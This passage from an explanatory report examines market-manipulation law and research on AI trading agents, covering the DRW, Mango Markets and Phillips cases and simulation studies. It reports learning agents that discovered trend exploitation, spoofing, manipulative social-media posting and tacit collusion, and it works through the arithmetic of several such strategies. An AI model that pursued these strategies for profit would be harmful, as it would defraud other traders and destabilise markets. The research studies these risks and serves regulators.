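Phillips's lawyers then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fisher, Hecker and colleagues (2026) argue that Congress exempted ordinary currency trades from the Commodity Exchange Act, so the government can't prosecute someone for those trades just because they affected a swap. They also argue that the act shouldn't apply to someone trading from South Africa through the Singapore branch of a Japanese bank. They don't ask the court to decide whether a real trade can be manipulative.

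Lower courts have disagreed for decades about whether real trades alone can count as manipulation. In 2001 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld sanctions against brokers who had supported a share's price with real purchases. That year, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, rejected a claim against a lender accused of selling a company's shares heavily to push down the price. The court required evidence that something beyond the sales had put false information into the market.

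The case for liability is that other traders treat an order as a sign of what somebody thinks the asset is worth. A sale made only to trigger an option doesn't reflect such an opinion, so it can mislead them even though the sale is real. The case against liability is that the seller really did want to sell at that price, and the buyer can't see the seller's purpose and was promised nothing about it. Every large trader also knows that their trades move prices, and many are pleased when a move helps their other positions.

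In 2007, a federal court in New York suggested a compromise under which a trade is manipulation only if the trader would not have made it without wanting to move the price. This protects a fund that has an ordinary reason to sell and also benefits from the fall. But two traders could still receive different verdicts for identical orders, depending on the evidence of what they were thinking. Phillips's messages supplied that evidence. India's securities regulator has made a related allegation against the trading firm Jane Street, which denies it.

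Manipulation is even harder to prove when its price effects are brief. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that other market activity can obscure the effect of "micro manipulations". If an AI agent moved a price for half a second, thousands of times a day, investigators would face this problem in every trade.

### CFTC v. Wilson and DRW

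In 2010 the Chicago trading firm DRW, founded by Don Wilson, studied a new interest rate futures contract that settled in cash every day. The buyer paid cash when rates fell and received cash when rates rose, which it could then invest at the higher rate. Comparable ordinary swaps included an interest adjustment that cancelled this advantage, but the new contract did not. DRW concluded that the contract was worth more than an ordinary swap and bought it while the market was pricing the two alike.

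The daily payments depended on a settlement price. The exchange set that price from bids placed during a 15-minute window each afternoon or, if there were none, from ordinary swap rates. For about seven months in 2011, DRW placed bids in that window above the ordinary swap rate but below its own estimate of the contract's value. The settlement price rose, so the other side had to pay DRW. The CFTC sued in 2013, alleging that DRW had made at least $20 million.

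Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW on every claim in November 2018. Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* describes Wilson's efforts to move the price as both admitted and successful, so the case depended on whether the resulting price was artificial. The judge found that it wasn't, because DRW's bids were real offers that anyone could accept and DRW had good reason to think the contract was worth more than it was bidding. "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction," he wrote. The CFTC had argued, in effect, that a price was artificial if someone's wish to influence it had helped to produce it. The judge objected that this would merge two elements of the offence, since proof of intent would also prove artificiality.

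The CFTC did not appeal, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling*. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) interprets the ruling to mean that open-market trades that help a trader's position in an illiquid market don't create liability without further evidence that the trader intended to cause artificial prices. The firm adds that it is unclear how the ruling applies to the fraud-based provision Congress added in 2010.

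An agent could plausibly have found DRW's strategy, which relied on a mispriced contract and a settlement formula that let a few bids move the price. DRW's bids moved the price towards what the evidence suggested the contract was worth, so they probably did not harm the market. The ruling offers much less protection to an agent that pushes a price away from any sensible estimate of value.

### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

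Avraham Eisenberg did this in October 2022. Mango Markets was a decentralised finance platform where users could borrow cryptocurrency against the value of their positions. They could also trade a perpetual future, a contract with no expiry date that followed the price of the platform's own token, MNGO.

As WilmerHale describes the trade, Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite positions in the perpetual future, one that gained if MNGO rose and one that gained if it fell. Eisenberg then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms. The price jumped, the first position appeared to be worth far more, and Eisenberg borrowed against it. Eisenberg then sold MNGO, which drove the price down, and borrowed against the second position. The loans totaled more than $100 million, nearly everything on the lending platform. Four days later, Eisenberg described this on Twitter as a "highly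 profitable trading strategy" and said the actions were legal and took place on the open market.

In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (the general US offence of fraud by electronic communication). In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. His reasons differed between the charges, and the ruling supports the idea of a lawful exploit less than someone reading the headlines might think.

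The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place. Eisenberg was not in New York at the time, and Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two local links prosecutors relied on. One of the other trading platforms used a vendor whose Manhattan staff had helped spot the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes, but WilmerHale reports that he still found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. The government could therefore bring these charges again, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government had to decide whether to do so.

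The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, partly because prosecutors had not shown a false statement. They had argued that anyone pressing the "borrow" button implied that their collateral was sound. But the platform had measured the collateral's market value automatically, and the judge found no rule against manipulation and no requirement to repay. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the government argued in its appeal brief of 22 December 2025 that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the judge ignored a user guide requiring borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a lawyer citing the acquittal in defence of two brothers accused of tricking automated crypto traders.

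Supporters of the slogan "code is law" hold that anything a blockchain program allows is permitted. The acquittal supports this view on fraud against the program itself but gives it little support on manipulation because, as WilmerHale points out, the judge assessed the purchases on other platforms by their effect on the wider market. An agent that found the same strategy would have followed every instruction in Mango's code and could still have manipulated the price of MNGO.

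Prosecutors often turn to fraud charges because proving that a price was artificial is so hard, but fraud charges can also fail. Mark Johnson, a former head of currency trading at a large bank, learned in 2011 that a client needed to buy about £2.25 billion at the 3 p.m. benchmark rate. Johnson's desk bought pounds beforehand, including £1.2 billion in the last six minutes, and the bank made about $7 million. A jury convicted Johnson of wire fraud in 2017. WilmerHale explains that the Second Circuit overturned the conviction because the Supreme Court had rejected one of the prosecution's two theories of fraud, and the other was too weak to support the verdict alone.

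### When no human had the purpose

Eisenberg and Phillips both described their aims in writing. Coscia told a programmer what the software should do, and the programmer testified about it. A developer who trains an agent to maximize profit gives no such instruction. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) says the law of manipulation was "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Ropes & Gray (2026) raises the same difficulty for section 10(b) and wire fraud when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself.

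Suppose a firm's agent learns the margin-call strategy, and nobody at the firm knows. The developer and the trader who switched the agent on both meant to make money, which is lawful. US courts usually attribute an employee's intent to the company, but a model is neither an employee nor a legal person, so there is no unlawful intent to attribute. On this view, even with complete evidence of what the agent did, there may be no violation under a statute that requires intent.

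That gap narrows once someone at the firm understands the strategy. If a risk manager sees that the profits come from forced sales and leaves the agent running, continuing starts to look intentional. Deliberately not looking isn't safe either, since US courts can treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and takes steps to avoid confirming it as if they knew. The difficult period is before anyone understands the strategy, when a fast agent can do a lot of damage.

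Investigators could test an AI trading agent in a way they can't test a human trader. They could run a copy of the agent in a simulated market without the indebted investors and see whether it still makes the first sale. If it doesn't, the sale depended on the cascade. This is close to the test of whether a trader would have traded but for the wish to move the price. Investigators would need access to the version of the model that made the trades and a realistic simulation. A court would also have to accept a pattern of behaviour as a substitute for purpose, and current US law gives it little basis for doing so.

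Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, treats this as part of a wider problem that also includes faked images and false reports. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises the argument that legislators designed corporate and securities law for people with "discernable bad intentions", while an opaque algorithm can make its own decisions without a culpable state of mind. Manabat (2026), in *Artificial Insider*, adds that in the related field of insider trading, penalties and moral pressure restrain people but not AI systems. The law can still punish the owner, but that deters only if the owner can foresee what the system will do.

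In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) draws on simulation studies with coauthors, calls the problem for manipulation law "serious and imminent", and makes a provisional case for reform. There are several ways to reform the law, and each has a serious weakness.

### Recklessness, supervision and liability by effect

The smallest change would be to rely on recklessness, which section 10(b) and the fraud-based commodities provision already largely allow. A firm that gave an agent money and market access without testing its behavior might be reckless about the danger that it would manipulate the market. This approach would work reasonably well for known forms of manipulation. If agents had repeatedly learned to spoof in published experiments, a firm could hardly claim that the danger wasn't obvious.

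A recklessness standard would work badly for a new exploit, because the first firm to suffer from one can truthfully say that nobody had thought of it. The standard is also hard to apply to open-market manipulation, where only the trader's purpose makes a trade wrongful, because it is unclear what a trader without that purpose has been reckless about. A fund that carelessly moves a price by selling too fast has traded badly, but most people wouldn't call it a manipulator. If recklessness about price impact were enough for liability, many ordinary large trades would be at risk.

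Under a duty to supervise, a firm's liability depends on whether it took reasonable care, so the agent's purpose need not be proved. The CFTC can already penalise the firms it registers for poor supervision even when it proves no other violation, whereas the SEC's main power to penalise brokers for poor supervision requires a violation by the person they failed to supervise. If an agent can't commit manipulation because it has no intent, the SEC may be unable to use that power. Lawmakers could fix this. A more serious problem is that a firm can test carefully, keep good records and still miss a strategy that no test was looking for. The firm would then have met its duty, and the harm would have no remedy. The duty also applies only to those whom a regulator supervises, so it would have done little about Mango Markets.

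The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US bill that Rauterberg's research partly inspired, comes close to combining supervision with strict liability. The version senators introduced in December 2023 would have made anyone who deploys an AI model responsible for its conduct as if it were their own, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. This would solve the problem of attribution, but a court would still have to decide when an agent's real trades amount to a violation.

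Liability by effect goes furthest. It would make a firm responsible for misleading signals or artificial prices even if no one intended them, much as Article 12 does. Its biggest weakness is that legitimate trading can have the same effects. If a pension fund sells 1,000 of the invented shares to pay its members, it sets off the same margin calls, so a regulator that punished the effect would have to punish the fund. Large investors would then trade more slowly or hold less, and market makers might withdraw sooner in a falling market.

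Article 12 limits this risk by requiring a misleading signal or an abnormal or artificial price, and by offering a defence. But the defence depends on accepted market practices, and regulators have approved very few of them, so ordinary traders rely mainly on the regulator's judgement of what is misleading or abnormal. A trader's purpose tends to matter in that judgement, because the easiest way to show that a sale was not misleading is to explain the reason for it. An AI agent's owner may have no explanation beyond the expected profit.

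Lin's own proposal focuses more on penalties than on the definition of manipulation. Lin wants the SEC and Justice Department to seek heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct, but to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it. The model is the "culpability score" in US sentencing guidelines, which rises with aggravating factors and falls if the company had a sound compliance programme. Critics say this kind of regulation by enforcement leaves firms uncertain and can punish the same violation differently, and Lin accepts that it would have to come with clear public guidance. The score would give firms a reason to look for problems in their agents, but it only adjusts the penalty once liability is established, so it doesn't help when a case fails for lack of intent.

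### Which strategies fall where

Applied to particular strategies, and assuming that each takes place in a market the rules cover, the tests give roughly these results:

| Strategy | United States | EU and UK civil law |
|---|---|---|
| Selling heavily on a forecast from public news | Lawful | Lawful |
| Selling 1,000 shares on each side of a clock minute, because of a forecast | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
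| Bidding in a settlement window at a price one honestly thinks fair | Lawful after DRW, at least as price manipulation | Probably lawful, depending on what counts as artificial |
| Buying a token to inflate collateral, as Eisenberg did | Unlawful manipulation, if a court has jurisdiction | Unlawful in covered instruments |
| Selling to set off margin calls, on a person's written plan | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
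| The same sales by an agent, with a human who understood but left no record | Probably unlawful but very hard to prove | Arguable from the effects |
| The same sales by an agent that nobody understood | Possibly no violation | Arguable from the effects |
| Placing orders that an agent has learned always to cancel before they trade | Spoofing only if a person had the intent | Unlawful if the orders give misleading signals |

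"Unprovable" therefore covers two situations in American law. In some cases a person had the forbidden purpose but investigators can't show it, and better records, whistleblowers or tests on the model could help. In other cases nobody had the purpose. Better evidence would then confirm that the firm had broken no intent-based rule, so only a change in the law would reach those cases.

In the second situation, the agent's location also matters. The same learned pattern of placing and cancelling orders could break the civil rule in London but fall outside the spoofing ban in Chicago. The law has a separate gap when two agents learn not to compete with each other, because the main laws against collusion require an agreement.

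## How trading agents learn to profit by moving prices

Trading to move a price normally loses money. Buying pushes the price up, so each further share costs more, and selling pushes it down again. In the invented order book, buying 1,000 shares and then selling them loses £62. An agent trained to make a profit should learn to avoid such trades, unless something else in the market makes up the loss.

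### Why a round trip normally loses

Suppose every share bought raises the price by a fixed amount, λ, and every share sold lowers it by λ. An agent that buys *q* shares, starting from a price of *P*, pushes the price up to *P* + λ*q* and pays an average of *P* + λ*q*/2 per share. Selling them pushes the price back down to *P*, and the agent receives the same average price. It breaks even before costs and loses money after fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

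Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, asked when a trader can't profit on average from a round trip (a set of trades that leaves their holdings unchanged), however they split and time the orders. They assumed that the trader can't predict the news and that a trade of a given size has the same effect whenever it happens. Under those conditions, no round trip makes money on average if and only if the lasting part of the price impact is proportional to the size of the trade. The temporary part, which fades as the order book refills, doesn't have to be proportional.

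Proportionality matters because without it an agent can profit by buying and selling in orders of different sizes. If lasting impact grew with the square root of an order's size, one share might move the price by 1p and 100 shares by 10p. An agent could then buy 100 shares one at a time, raising the price by £1, and sell them in a single block, lowering it by only 10p. It would pay on average about 50p above the starting price and receive about 95p above it, making 45p a share. A change in liquidity can have a similar effect. An agent that buys in a quiet hour, when each purchase moves the price a lot, may be able to sell in a busy hour without pushing the price all the way back.

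### When moving the price pays

The theorem counts only the profit on the shares themselves, and it assumes that other traders' responses never vary. An agent can still profit by moving the price if it holds something else whose value depends on that price, or if it finds people who buy because the price has risen or who must sell because it has fallen.

The simplest case involves a derivative. Suppose the agent has a contract with a bank that settles in cash at noon. For each share the contract covers, the bank pays the agent any fall in the best bid below £10.00, and the agent pays the bank any rise above it. A second before noon, the agent borrows 1,000 shares and sells them for £9,969, which lowers the best bid to £9.80. After the contract settles, the agent buys the shares back for £10,031.

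| Shares the contract covers | Gain on the contract | Loss on the shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £62 | −£62 |
| 310 | £62 | £62 | £0 |
| 1,000 | £200 | £62 | £138 |
| 10,000 | £2,000 | £62 | £1,938 |

The loss on the shares is the cost of moving the settlement price, and it stays the same however large the contract is. More generally, suppose that selling *q* shares moves the settlement price by λ*q* and costs *cq*² to carry out and reverse. With a contract on *D* shares, the profit is λ*qD* − *cq*². This is highest when *q* is λ*D*/2*c*, where the profit is λ²*D*²/4*c*, so doubling the contract quadruples the profit. The danger is therefore greatest where a large derivatives market settles against a thinly traded asset. This is how Phillips's currency option paid out and how the positions that Eisenberg borrowed against gained value.

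The bank would lose £2,000 in the last row of the table, so it has a reason to resist. If it bid for another 1,000 shares at £10.00 just before noon, its bid and the existing demand for 200 shares at that price would absorb the whole sale, and the contract would pay nothing. The strategy depends on the other side being slow, unaware or short of cash.

Trend followers can make buying shares and then selling them profitable for an agent, even without a derivative. Suppose a share is worth £10 and each share traded moves the price by 1p. An agent buys 100 shares at an average of £10.50, which raises the price to £11.00. Trend followers see the rise and buy 80 shares, which takes the price to £11.80. The agent then sells its 100 shares at an average of £11.30 and makes £80. The trend followers paid an average of £11.40 for their 80 shares, so they have lost £112 once the price returns to £10.

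Forced sellers are more predictable than trend followers because they can't change their minds. In the earlier margin-call example, the lender's formula fixed the price at which investors had to sell and the number of shares, so the agent knew where to place its own bid. Stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, create similar targets when other traders can guess those levels.

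### Experiments in which agents discovered manipulation

An agent doesn't need to understand any of this to profit from it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program would find the trend-follower strategy when its builder had not thought of it. Mizuta built a simulated exchange where 900 ordinary traders bought and sold one company's shares. Each trader forecast the price from a mix of the shares' fixed underlying value, the recent trend and random noise.

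Mizuta added a trader to this market that could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, chose the trader's actions. The algorithm began with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions and ran each list through the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists, replaced most of the others with random mixtures of those 400, and changed some actions at random. It repeated this process for 1,500 generations, running the market 15 million times in total.

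The winning list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. The program then slowed its buying, but the price kept rising because the ordinary traders were following the trend it had created. The program sold its shares to them at the higher price. Mizuta had instructed it only to earn a profit and had given it no strategy to imitate.

Mizuta also ran the same search on a fixed record of prices, which the program's trades could not affect. This is backtesting, the usual way to evaluate a trading program. The search found only an ordinary strategy of buying when the price was below the share's underlying value. This contrast is the paper's most useful result because it links the manipulation to training in a market that responds to the program's trades.

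The experiment shows that such a discovery is possible, which Mizuta says was its only aim, but it provides little evidence of how likely one is. Mizuta ran the full search once, and every run of the market used the same traders making the same random choices, so the program found a fixed sequence of actions for one market rather than a rule it could apply to others. The design also made trend following easy to exploit, since the weight a trader gave to the trend could be up to 100 times the highest possible weight on underlying value.

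Spoofing works through orders that may never trade. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured the opportunity for it in real data from Nasdaq, the American share exchange. They compared the number of shares waiting at the best bid, *V*<sub>b</sub>, with the number waiting at the best offer, *V*<sub>a</sub>:

imbalance = (*V*<sub>b</sub> − *V*<sub>a</sub>) / (*V*<sub>b</sub> + *V*<sub>a</sub>)

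They called the book buy-heavy when its imbalance was above a third, sell-heavy when it was below minus a third, and neutral in between. The invented book has 200 shares at the best bid and 300 at the best offer, so its imbalance is −0.2, which is neutral. If an agent offers another 2,000 shares at £10.02, the imbalance falls to −0.84, which is sell-heavy. Other traders may take this as a sign that the price is about to fall and hurry to sell, which makes it more likely that someone will sell to the agent at its bid of £10.00.

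Traders on Nasdaq respond to the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. In April 2023, immediate orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller when the book was buy-heavy, but they still totaled about 33 shares a second, compared with 9 when it was sell-heavy.

Cartea and colleagues then modelled a market maker that hands its decisions to a learning algorithm. The algorithm's score is the market maker's wealth minus a penalty for holding too large a position in either direction. It can place various kinds of ordinary orders, none of which is a spoof by itself. In the model, spoofing means placing a large order on one side of the book just before an order on the other side. The researchers worked out the best strategy mathematically rather than training a particular algorithm,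 so their result applies to any algorithm of this general type that learns well enough to find it.

For each share examined, the best strategy under the measured market conditions included spoofing over a range of penalties. The more tolerant the market maker was of holding a large position, the more often it spoofed, because accidentally trading on the spoof order then mattered less. A risk manager who relaxed an ordinary position limit could therefore unknowingly cause it to spoof. When the gap between the best bid and offer narrowed, spoofing became worthwhile for a smaller range of penalties.

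In some situations the algorithm did better if its spoof order was filled, because the order had unbalanced the order book and the algorithm could quickly reverse the trade at a profit. A ban on orders that a trader intends to cancel is poorly suited to such an order.

The model's weak point is that the other traders respond to the order book in the same way however often it misleads them. The model also has no regulator. Cartea (2020) included an expected fine in an earlier model and found that the trader spoofed less as the fine rose and stopped altogether when it was large enough. Developers could include such a fine in an agent's training, but only if they had thought of spoofing beforehand.

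### An agent with a language model to command

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader a new way to move prices by connecting it to a small language model from Meta that wrote social media posts about shares. In 2022 Byrd had found that such a trader could learn to spoof by trial and error when others in the market watched the order book. This time Byrd looked for something closer to a pump and dump, in which a trader talks up a share and then sells it.

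The simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose two numbers. The first set how much to buy or sell, and the second set the mood of its next post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Its only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and it was given no information about what the second number did. A separate program, the sentiment trader, read a sample of posts each minute and bought or sold according to their mood.

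Byrd first ran both programs without letting the learning trader post, and it made about $533 a day on average. With posts, it made about $803 a day, or 50% more, and the sentiment trader lost more. The learning trader had evidently found posts that led the sentiment trader to trade in its favour.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For most of the shares, results varied by more than $1,000 from one trial to the next, and the gain appeared in seven of the nine assets. Byrd also evaluated the trader on the same hour of data used to train it. In a separate test without the sentiment trader, its average profit fell from more than $500 on the training hour to about $20 on a later half hour of the same day. A strategy that is profitable only on its training data would not threaten a real market. The sentiment trader was also easy to exploit because it could not learn to discount the posts, and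 Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The learning programs in these experiments mostly manipulated prices alone. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied what happens when several learn together. Knowledge at Wharton's article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (13 October 2026) is based on their working paper.

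*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against prices that look wrong, but their resources are limited. A few speculators have information about the asset's value, and each trades enough to affect the price.

The speculators could profit by together using the lone agent's strategy from the trend-follower example. They would all buy, wait for the feedback investors to push the price higher, and sell to them. The strategy also works in reverse, with the price pushed below the asset's value. But two obstacles make it hard to sustain without an agreement.

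One obstacle is the temptation to sell early. Suppose two speculators each hold 50 of the 100 shares in the example when the price reaches £11.80. If they sell together, each gets an average of £11.30 a share. If one sells first, it gets an average of £11.55 and the other gets £11.05. Both want to sell first, and each knows the other does too, so the plan can fail just when the bubble is large enough to be worth exploiting. Economists call this time inconsistency because a plan that suits everyone at the start no longer suits them later.

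The other obstacle is that the speculators have few ways to punish one another. If one doesn't join in the early buying, no large bubble forms, so the others can't punish that speculator by bursting it. Dou and colleagues showed mathematically that such bubbles can nonetheless exist in equilibrium, meaning that no speculator gains by departing from the plan. Their proof left open whether learning algorithms would find such an equilibrium.

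To test this, they replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. Goldstein (2026) explains the method in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. Each program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every market situation, and adjusts one estimate after each trade. For example, if new experience has a weight of 10% and an action estimated to pay £100 earns £150, the new estimate is £105. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, which it does less often as training goes on.

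Goldstein calls the basic version "reactive" because it responds only to past outcomes. The new study gave the programs a planning component, in a design known as coupled Q-learning, so they could anticipate how a trade would change the situations they faced later. Planning matters because the early purchases in a bubble raise the speculators' own costs and pay off only after others have followed.

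When feedback trading was strong, the programs with planning settled on destabilising strategies. In Goldstein's example, the asset's true value rose, and the programs bought together, driving the price well above the new value. They then sold together as the price came back down, profiting at the expense of investors who had followed the trend. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. Their strategies used price triggers, which change a trader's behaviour when the price crosses a threshold. Neither the reactive programs nor the benchmark without collusion produced the same pattern.

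In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) describes the second half of the pattern as a crash-like reversal. The price moved further than the news justified and then fell back to about the right level. This raised volatility, and anyone who had to trade in between traded at a misleading price. If traders had borrowed money, such a reversal could also trigger margin calls, which would make it worse, but the published descriptions of the study don't mention borrowing.

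This is the best evidence so far that agents could learn to destabilise a market for profit, but it depends heavily on the feedback investors, who keep following the price after losing money by doing so. Many real investors follow trends, but they can lose their capital, change their rules or give up. The simulation can't show how much trend following a real market contains or how much of it the strategy needs, so both would have to be estimated from market data.

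Goldstein argues that results from AI agents transfer to real markets more easily than results from laboratory experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. But an algorithm trained in a real market would still face different opponents, prices and rules, so it might learn a different strategy.

### Hall's thought experiment

In a 2024 speech, two years before these talks, Hall described an imaginary agent that arrives at much the same strategy by itself. Hall distinguished traders who study what an asset is worth from traders who study what other traders are about to do, and imagined a neural network of each kind. Val, the first kind, tends to move prices towards their proper level, while Flo, the second, trades without regard to that level.

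If Flo expects heavy selling, it will sell an asset that is already underpriced and push the price further from its value. The argument's first assumption, that Flo can predict other traders' orders, is hardly speculative. Hall notes that high-frequency firms already try to do this over short periods, and the Nasdaq figures show how much information the order book contains about who will trade next.

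Flo then trains in a market with other agents that respond to its behaviour, so it learns what its orders cause as well as what they predict. Mizuta's program learned what its orders caused when the market responded to it, but not when prices were fixed.

Sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt Val, whose models assume that prices will behave as they have before. Flo can learn to profit from these shifts, and Hall worries most that it would then have a reason to make them more likely or larger. At the extreme, Flo might learn that an unstable market offers the largest profits, and so amplify any outside shock.

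The planning study supports a limited version of this. Its programs exaggerated a real change in value because doing so was profitable. Mizuta's program did not need an outside shock. But each had learned a profitable path for prices in one particular market, which is much less than learning that instability is profitable in general. To profit from causing serious disorder, an agent would also have to close its position while other traders were withdrawing their orders.

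Hall adds that Flo's tendency to amplify shocks might appear only when a shock hits. None of the experiments here tested for that. It could happen with a Q-learning table, which stores separate estimates for calm and panicking markets, because a test in calm conditions would use only the calm-market estimates. The separation also makes the behaviour hard to learn, since the agent can update its panic estimates only during panics. If a severe shock comes on one trading day in 500, an agent would see about five in ten years. Realistically, it could learn what to do in a panic only from simulated ones, which would reflect its developers' assumptions.

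Recent experiments with language models contrast with Flo in some respects. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study from September 2026, simulated a market with language-model traders, a market maker and noise traders, whose trades are not based on information. It reports that as language models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's fair value, for all three families of models. The models identified when the price was too high or too low and traded to correct it. They behaved alike, but this did not destabilise the simulated market.

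Those models had the same job as Val and could see a gap between price and value to trade on. The result is good evidence that a language model won't necessarily chase a trend, but it doesn't show what the same model would do after long training to make a profit in a market full of trend followers.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in simulations, a few hundred agents programmed to imitate the decisions of three language models caused and amplified flash crashes that the simulated exchange's trading pause missed. Such crashes can happen without any agent having learned that crashes are profitable. If many agents make similar decisions and sell at once, the price can collapse while all of them lose money. This route to disruption differs from Flo's, and a firm that looked only for agents profiting from chaos would not find it.

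*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a November survey of language-model trading agents, finds similar disagreement across the field. In one study it covers, up to 1,000 simulated investors produced bubbles as optimism spread among them. In Federal Reserve experiments, by contrast, language models copied others less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. The results evidently depend on the model, the instructions and the market's design, so neither set of results establishes how agents would behave in a real market.

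Hall presented Flo as a possible future risk and reported not seeing this behaviour in the market. Human traders already have the same incentive, which market abuse rules try to contain, and Hall suggested training agents to respect those rules. A later section examines this and other remedies.

### What the simulations leave out

Trading costs are the most obvious omission. Byrd's trader paid no fixed charge per trade, and Mizuta's model has no fees. Fees would matter little for a strategy that earns 80p a share by creating a bubble, but a fee of half a penny would take much of the profit from a spoofing strategy that earns a penny a share.

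How other traders respond matters more. Most of the victims in these experiments follow fixed rules, so an agent can exploit the same weakness millions of times. In a real market, successful manipulation gives the losers a reason to change their behaviour and other traders a reason to copy or oppose it. If a second trader expected the agent in the trend-follower example to sell at £11.80, it could sell first and take much of the profit. Such competition may keep many exploits small or brief, but it can also make trading more disorderly while they last, because everyone who has recognised the pattern will rush to sell before the others.

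Surveillance would change the calculation too. The derivative trade earned £1,938. If it carried a 1% chance of a £150,000 fine, the expected fine would be £1,500 and the trade would still be profitable on average. At a 2% chance, the expected fine would be £3,000 and the trade would lose money on average. But the fine would deter an agent only if it counted against the agent's score in training.

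Market experience is the scarcest resource for training these agents. If each run of Mizuta's simulated market stood for one trading day, 15 million runs would represent about 60,000 years of trading. The shortage is less severe for high-frequency agents, so short-lived tricks such as spoofing are easier to learn than inflating a bubble over several weeks. For slower strategies, a firm with detailed records of how markets respond to its own orders could build a more realistic simulation than most academics can.

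A language model might also avoid much of this search. Its training data probably describes spoofing, pump and dump schemes and margin spirals, so it could propose such a strategy without millions of attempts. There is little evidence from live trading on whether it would then carry one out for profit, with money at stake and opponents who react. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, measures of herding and of similarity between agents' positions already exist, but none of the studies it reviewed applied them to agents in live markets or recorded coordination between agents at different firms.

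## Collusion that no one agreed to

Traders who have the same information compete to profit from it. If each of them traded a little less, the price would move less against them and they could all make more money. People usually have to talk to each other to arrange this, and prosecutors can use their messages to convict them. Learning algorithms may achieve the same result without communicating. Algorithmic collusion, in which learning algorithms sustain less competitive prices or trading without any agreement between their owners, is probably the clearest example of a lawful exploit.

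### What competition law forbids

In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high simply by recognising their common interest, is not in itself unlawful. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, but it lets each firm watch and adapt to its rivals. If two firms have never discussed their trading programs, and the programs have never exchanged messages, there is no agreement and probably no concerted practice. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, write that collusion of this kind "remains largely unaddressed under current law".

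Manipulation law doesn't help much because it deals with trades and orders, while the harm here comes from trades that nobody makes. A speculator generally has no duty to trade. A firm's legal position in a manipulation case also gets worse once someone there understands the strategy. With collusion, a manager may notice that the firm's agent and its rivals are all holding back from trading, and leave the agent running, without having agreed to anything.

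A court may find that competitors have an agreement through a shared supplier if they knowingly rely on it to pool their confidential data. The US Justice Department made a similar claim in 2024 against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. Firms that build their agents separately face less legal risk.

### How two programs learn to hold back

Suppose that every morning two traders learn that a new asset will be worth £1.20 more than its current price by the evening. Each share they buy raises the price by 1p, and for simplicity both pay the final price. Each can buy 30 shares or 40, and earns the following:

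| | Other trader buys 30 | Other trader buys 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 30 | £18 | £15 |
| Buy 40 | £20 | £16 |

Buying 40 pays more that day, whatever the other trader does. Two traders who cared only about that day would therefore both buy 40 and make £16 each, although they could have made £18.

They can do better if they base tomorrow's orders on what happened today. Neither sees the other's order, but both see the price, which rises by 60p if both bought 30 and by at least 70p if either bought 40. Each could buy 30 after a 60p rise and 40 after a larger one.

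Q-learning, the method behind the planning experiments, can arrive at that rule. After each round, a program updates one entry in its table of estimated payoffs:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + ρ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and π is the profit it earned. The last term is the highest estimate in the table for the next situation, *s*′. New experience has a weight of α, and a pound in the next round is worth ρ pounds now.

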